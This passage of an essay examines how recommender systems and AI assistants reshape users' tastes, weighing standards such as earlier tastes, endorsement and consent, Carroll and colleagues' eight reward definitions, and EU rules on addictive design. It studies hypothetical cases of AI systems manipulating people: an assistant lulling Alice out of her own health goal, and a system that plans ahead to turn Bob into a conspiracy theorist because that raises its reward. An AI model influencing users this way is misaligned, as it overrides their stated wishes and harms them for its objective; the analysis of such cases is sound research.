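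This affects how far we can trust existing estimates. Allcott and colleagues estimated how long a cut in phone use lasts, using apps as they were in 2020. We could expect a similar estimate for coffee to stay fairly stable, but an estimate for a feed partly reflects the recommender, so it may change when engineers retrain the system, even if people stay the same.

No model described here includes all the missing parts. Acemoglu and colleagues model a well-informed platform, but the user's tastes are fixed, as are the viewer's in Anwar and colleagues' model. Ichihashi and Kim include competing companies and a habit, but the companies can't respond to what a user does. Gilo and colleagues include friends and growing habits but no company that plans. The models of recommenders that shape tastes include a supplier that adjusts, but most leave out prices, rivals and friends.

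## By which tastes should a change of taste be judged?

A model that included the supplier might predict exactly how a feed will change someone's tastes, but it still wouldn't tell us whether the change is good for her. Suppose a woman dislikes opera. Her streaming service plays it to her anyway, and after four evenings she loves it. An evening of opera was worth −2 to her at first and is worth 8 now, while an evening of pop has always been worth 3. (The numbers are invented.)

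| Judged by | Ten evenings of opera | Ten evenings of pop |
|---|---|---|
| Her earlier tastes | −20 | 30 |
| Her later tastes | 80 | 30 |
| Her tastes on each evening | 40 | 30 |

Her earlier self would refuse the change, and her later self is glad of it.

A man who used to read novels in the evening might dislike short videos at first but come to watch them until two in the morning. He could value videos and novels just as she values opera and pop, yet wish most mornings that he had gone to bed earlier. Many people would welcome her change but not his, so a good standard should distinguish between them.

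### Earlier tastes, later tastes and an average

Judging by earlier tastes protects the man from the videos, but it also rules out opera and much of education. Judging by later tastes allows opera, but it also allows the videos if the man's choices at night reflect his tastes. It also favours anyone with the power to change tastes. If the service had taught the woman to love trance instead, she would now be glad of that. Her approval of opera therefore can't show that opera was the best taste to give her.

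In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses choices such as whether to become a parent, where a person's present values may favour one option and the values she would have afterwards another. He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, and argues that she should choose by a weighted average of their values. If the woman gives her earlier tastes a weight of a, ten evenings of opera are worth 80 − 100a, which beats pop if a is less than 0.5. Unlike λ in Bernheim and colleagues' model, a is the weight she ought to use, which may differ from the one she does use.

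Averaging over a person's selves lets no single self block a choice, which seems fair when she is deciding about her own life. It works less well when a company decides for her. If each evening's self counted equally, 361 of the 365 selves in the first year would have a taste acquired after four evenings. Pettigrew doesn't have to weight them equally, and half his book is about how to set the weights. But any weights that depend only on how much each self values each option will give the same result for the woman and the man if those values are the same.

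### A fixed underlying utility

Stigler and Becker would say that the woman's tastes never changed and that she has learned to get musical appreciation from opera. On that view, only one standard applies. Pettigrew calls this standard an "ur-utility" in a 2017 draft of his book, and he rejects it as a general solution.

The idea is hard to apply to the man. If he always wanted amusement, he has become better at getting it, but if he always wanted both amusement and rest, he is worse off. An economist could fit either description to his viewing record by adjusting the habit stock. The idea is still useful where a person's earlier and later selves clearly want the same thing. The man wanted enough sleep when he read novels and still wants it now, so we can count lost sleep against the videos without choosing between his earlier and later tastes.

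### Sour grapes

Earlier tastes have a further problem, which the philosopher Jon Elster described in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If only his wants matter, he loses nothing by going without. Elster objects that we can't use the fox's wants to justify keeping the grapes from him, because he stopped wanting them only when he couldn't have them. Elster calls a preference formed this way an adaptive preference.

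The woman's dislike of opera might be one. If her service had offered her nothing but pop for years, it would have partly shaped her earlier tastes, and judging a change by those tastes would protect the service's influence. The safe shifts that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed have the same problem, since one of their benchmarks is a user's initial tastes.

Elster objects to only some wants that adjust to circumstances. A Stoic may train himself to want only what he can have, which Elster calls character planning. In sour grapes, the fox's wants change through a process he isn't aware of. *Sour grapes and character planning* (Bovens, 1992) distinguishes the two by their results, since only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. The fox, for example, might still praise identical grapes on a lower branch. The man has a similar conflict if he picks videos every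 night but tells his children to read before bed.

Awareness alone is a poor test of whether a change of taste is acceptable. The children in Atkin's study who grew up on rice came to prefer it without noticing, and few people would say that anyone had wronged them. The man who watches the videos knows what they do to his evenings, but his knowing this does not show that the change is acceptable.

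### Endorsement and consent

We could instead ask people whether they endorse their new tastes on reflection. They would need to know how the tastes came about and, ideally, have spent a few weeks away from the service. The woman would probably endorse her love of opera. The man already regrets his videos each morning, so his new taste fails the test.

But a system can also change what people conclude when they reflect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and approves of what the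 assistant did, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

Asking people beforehand would catch this case, because Alice had said what she wanted. Consent also doesn't require anyone to already have their future tastes. The woman can agree to a process, such as hearing some unfamiliar music each week and stopping whenever she wants, without agreeing to love opera.

Consent has weaknesses too. In Bernheim and colleagues' model, a person can accept every small step towards a worldview she would have refused as a whole. The gym-goers in Acland and Levy's experiment didn't foresee the habit they would form, so their agreement to the month of visits was not fully informed. Meaningful consent would therefore require people to know roughly where a process leads and to have a chance to reconsider after a break.

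Requiring both consent beforehand and endorsement afterwards works better than requiring either alone. Consent protects Alice, and later endorsement protects someone who agreed without understanding the effects. Requiring both would also reject the opera case as it stands, because the service never asked. This is a modest drawback, since it could easily have done so.

Recent work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want, also puts more weight on how preferences change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that we can't tell from satisfied preferences whether a system respects people's agency or shapes what they want. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements shift over time. They may have either stopped weighing all the information or worked out what they think. An AI system should follow the change only in the second case, so its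 developers need to know what caused it.

### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll, Foote and colleagues studied the problem mathematically. Engineers usually describe a decision problem by its possible states, the available actions, a rule for what happens next and a fixed reward function that scores each step. In Carroll and colleagues' version, the reward function depends on θ, the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. State of mind here includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so a change in θ need not be a change in taste. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best when judged by every θ the person could reach.

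In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He values the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further showing at 100. The total is −100 after one showing, 0 after two and 100 after three, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that when only one change in θ is possible and it is irreversible, such a system will make the change if it plans far enough ahead and the best average reward after the change is higher than any available without it.

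They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. We therefore may not be able to determine from the mathematics alone which θ to trust.

They compare eight definitions of what the system should maximise.

| Definition | Tastes used to judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at the time | Rewards giving her tastes that are easier to satisfy |
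| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Permits any influence that she ends up approving of |
| Initial reward | Those she started with | Can lock them in, or lead her into a life she dislikes |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on improving them, and can still permit unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at the time, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
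| Myopic reward | Her present ones, for the next step only | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it, and the system may still move her away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

A system that judges by someone's initial tastes could still change them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet he hates it. By his initial tastes, the assistant should keep encouraging him for ever, even though he loses 10 units per step by his new tastes.

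The last definition, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), permits a course of action only if it scores at least as high as the system doing nothing under every θ the person could reach. It also excludes any option that passes this test if another passing option scores higher under some θ and no lower under any other. Bob would never see a conspiracy theory under this rule. But the rule can also block a change that scores higher than doing nothing under nearly every θ, because it scores lower under a single one.

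Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers may have to either add value cautiously, and risk doing very little, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### How much do these failures show?

These simple examples are enough to show that a definition can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. A service whose users mostly have stable tastes might do well with several of these definitions.

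ParetoUD can also be less restrictive than the examples suggest. Suppose the woman would listen to pop for forty evenings without the service, for a total of 120 units. The service can find her better pop, worth 4 an evening by both her earlier and later tastes. If it plays that on 34 evenings and opera on six, which is enough for her to acquire the taste, the total is 124 by her earlier tastes and 184 by her later ones. Both are above 120, so ParetoUD would allow this plan. A seventh evening of opera would reduce the first total to 118, so the rule would forbid it. The rule could also allow a service to show the man a few evenings of videos, but only if this left him no worse off by his earlier tastes than if the service had done nothing.

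A more basic reply is that the formal model leaves out the standards that best separated the two cases. Its reward functions score what happens under the system but can't directly score a change from one set of tastes to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that letting people evaluate such changes might capture legitimacy and autonomy better. The eight failures are therefore strong evidence against relying on any one set of tastes, but weaker evidence against asking people how they want their tastes to change.

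Three of the definitions also compare the system with doing nothing, which for a recommender could mean a chronological feed, a random one or no service at all. Each would lead to different tastes.

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that an acceptable compromise is possible, even if an ideal one is not. People without a theory of which wants count still manage to help friends whose wants are changing, and societies hold elections although no voting rule is perfect.

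### User controls and their defaults

Controls fit the endorsement standard well because they let people act on judgements they make away from the feed. In Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, most participants set limits for themselves and kept them. But the default setting for engaging features also matters. Having autoplay off by default is closer to consent, because users have to turn it on themselves. When it is on by default, they have to find the switch to stop it, perhaps at one in the morning with another video already playing.

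European legislators are now arguing about this choice. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which the European Parliament and the Council still have to debate. As Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) explains, adults could switch off four kinds of feature:

- automatic play, or other uninterrupted consumption without regular stopping points
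- notifications unrelated to the user's own activity
- rewards for using a service at set times or more often
- features that simulate a personal relationship

Minors would have no access to these features. The rule exempts companies covered by the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on protecting minors.

The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that it rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She advises a digital rights group that campaigns for stronger rules. She notes that 58% of consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in to these features. Those respondents already favoured regulation, so the figure is weak evidence about users in general. Present users' comfort with autoplay is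 also weak evidence, because they may have adapted to it. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Social Democrats in the Parliament want addictive features to require explicit consent and non-personalised recommendations to be the default.

Turning off autoplay would not change which videos the recommender chooses. Even turning off personalised ranking would not undo the recommender's earlier effects, as the follow lists in the X experiment show.

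### Taxes under present bias

As in the cigarette example, a corrective tax can make up for the later harm that a person with present bias ignores. Suppose an hour of late videos gives the man 6 units of pleasure and does 10 units of harm through lost sleep, but he counts only half of that harm at the time. He keeps watching because 6 is more than 5. A tax worth 5 units an hour would make up for the half he ignores, and he would go to bed.

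Allcott and colleagues' estimate of temptation would put such a tax at about $1.09 an hour on average. A uniform tax would be too high for people with little temptation and too low for those with a lot. It would also apply at the same rate to an hour of opera clips that the woman is glad to have watched.

The tax also relies on his long-run judgement staying the same. Suppose that, like Alice, he learns to worry less, and now values the lost sleep at only 4 units. The half he ignores is worth 2, so the tax falls to 2. He watches again, and by his new judgement he is right to, though his earlier self would object. Economists can use regret to set the tax only after deciding that the regretful self is the one to trust.

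### Rules against addictive design

Regulators can avoid part of this problem by restricting features that keep people watching whatever the content. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposed Act would treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* adds that authorities could act against a breach of the new rules without showing that it was likely to distort the average consumer's decision. They would not need to decide which of a user's tastes was right.

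Such rules can apply to features that people would endorse. A language app may reward daily practice the way a video app rewards daily viewing, and a learner may want the push. This is a good argument for letting adults turn the feature on instead of banning it.

The Commission is also using the Digital Services Act, already in force, which requires large platforms to reduce serious risks to their users. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke that law. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that the Commission considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, and that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports that the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram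 in July. None of these findings is final, and the companies can contest them.

Computer Weekly notes that US states have sued TikTok over addictive features, alleging damage to children's mental health. That claim doesn't depend on whether a child's earlier or later tastes count, since the child has reason to want good health at both times. Children are also less able than adults to give informed consent to having their tastes shaped.

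The Commission wants TikTok to introduce breaks, end infinite scroll and adapt its recommender. The last of these remedies is the most likely to affect what people come to like and the hardest to specify. A regulator can check whether autoplay is off without knowing users' tastes, but to decide whether a new ranking is better for users, it would have to choose a standard, such as what they say they want from the feed before they open it or what they still endorse after some weeks away.
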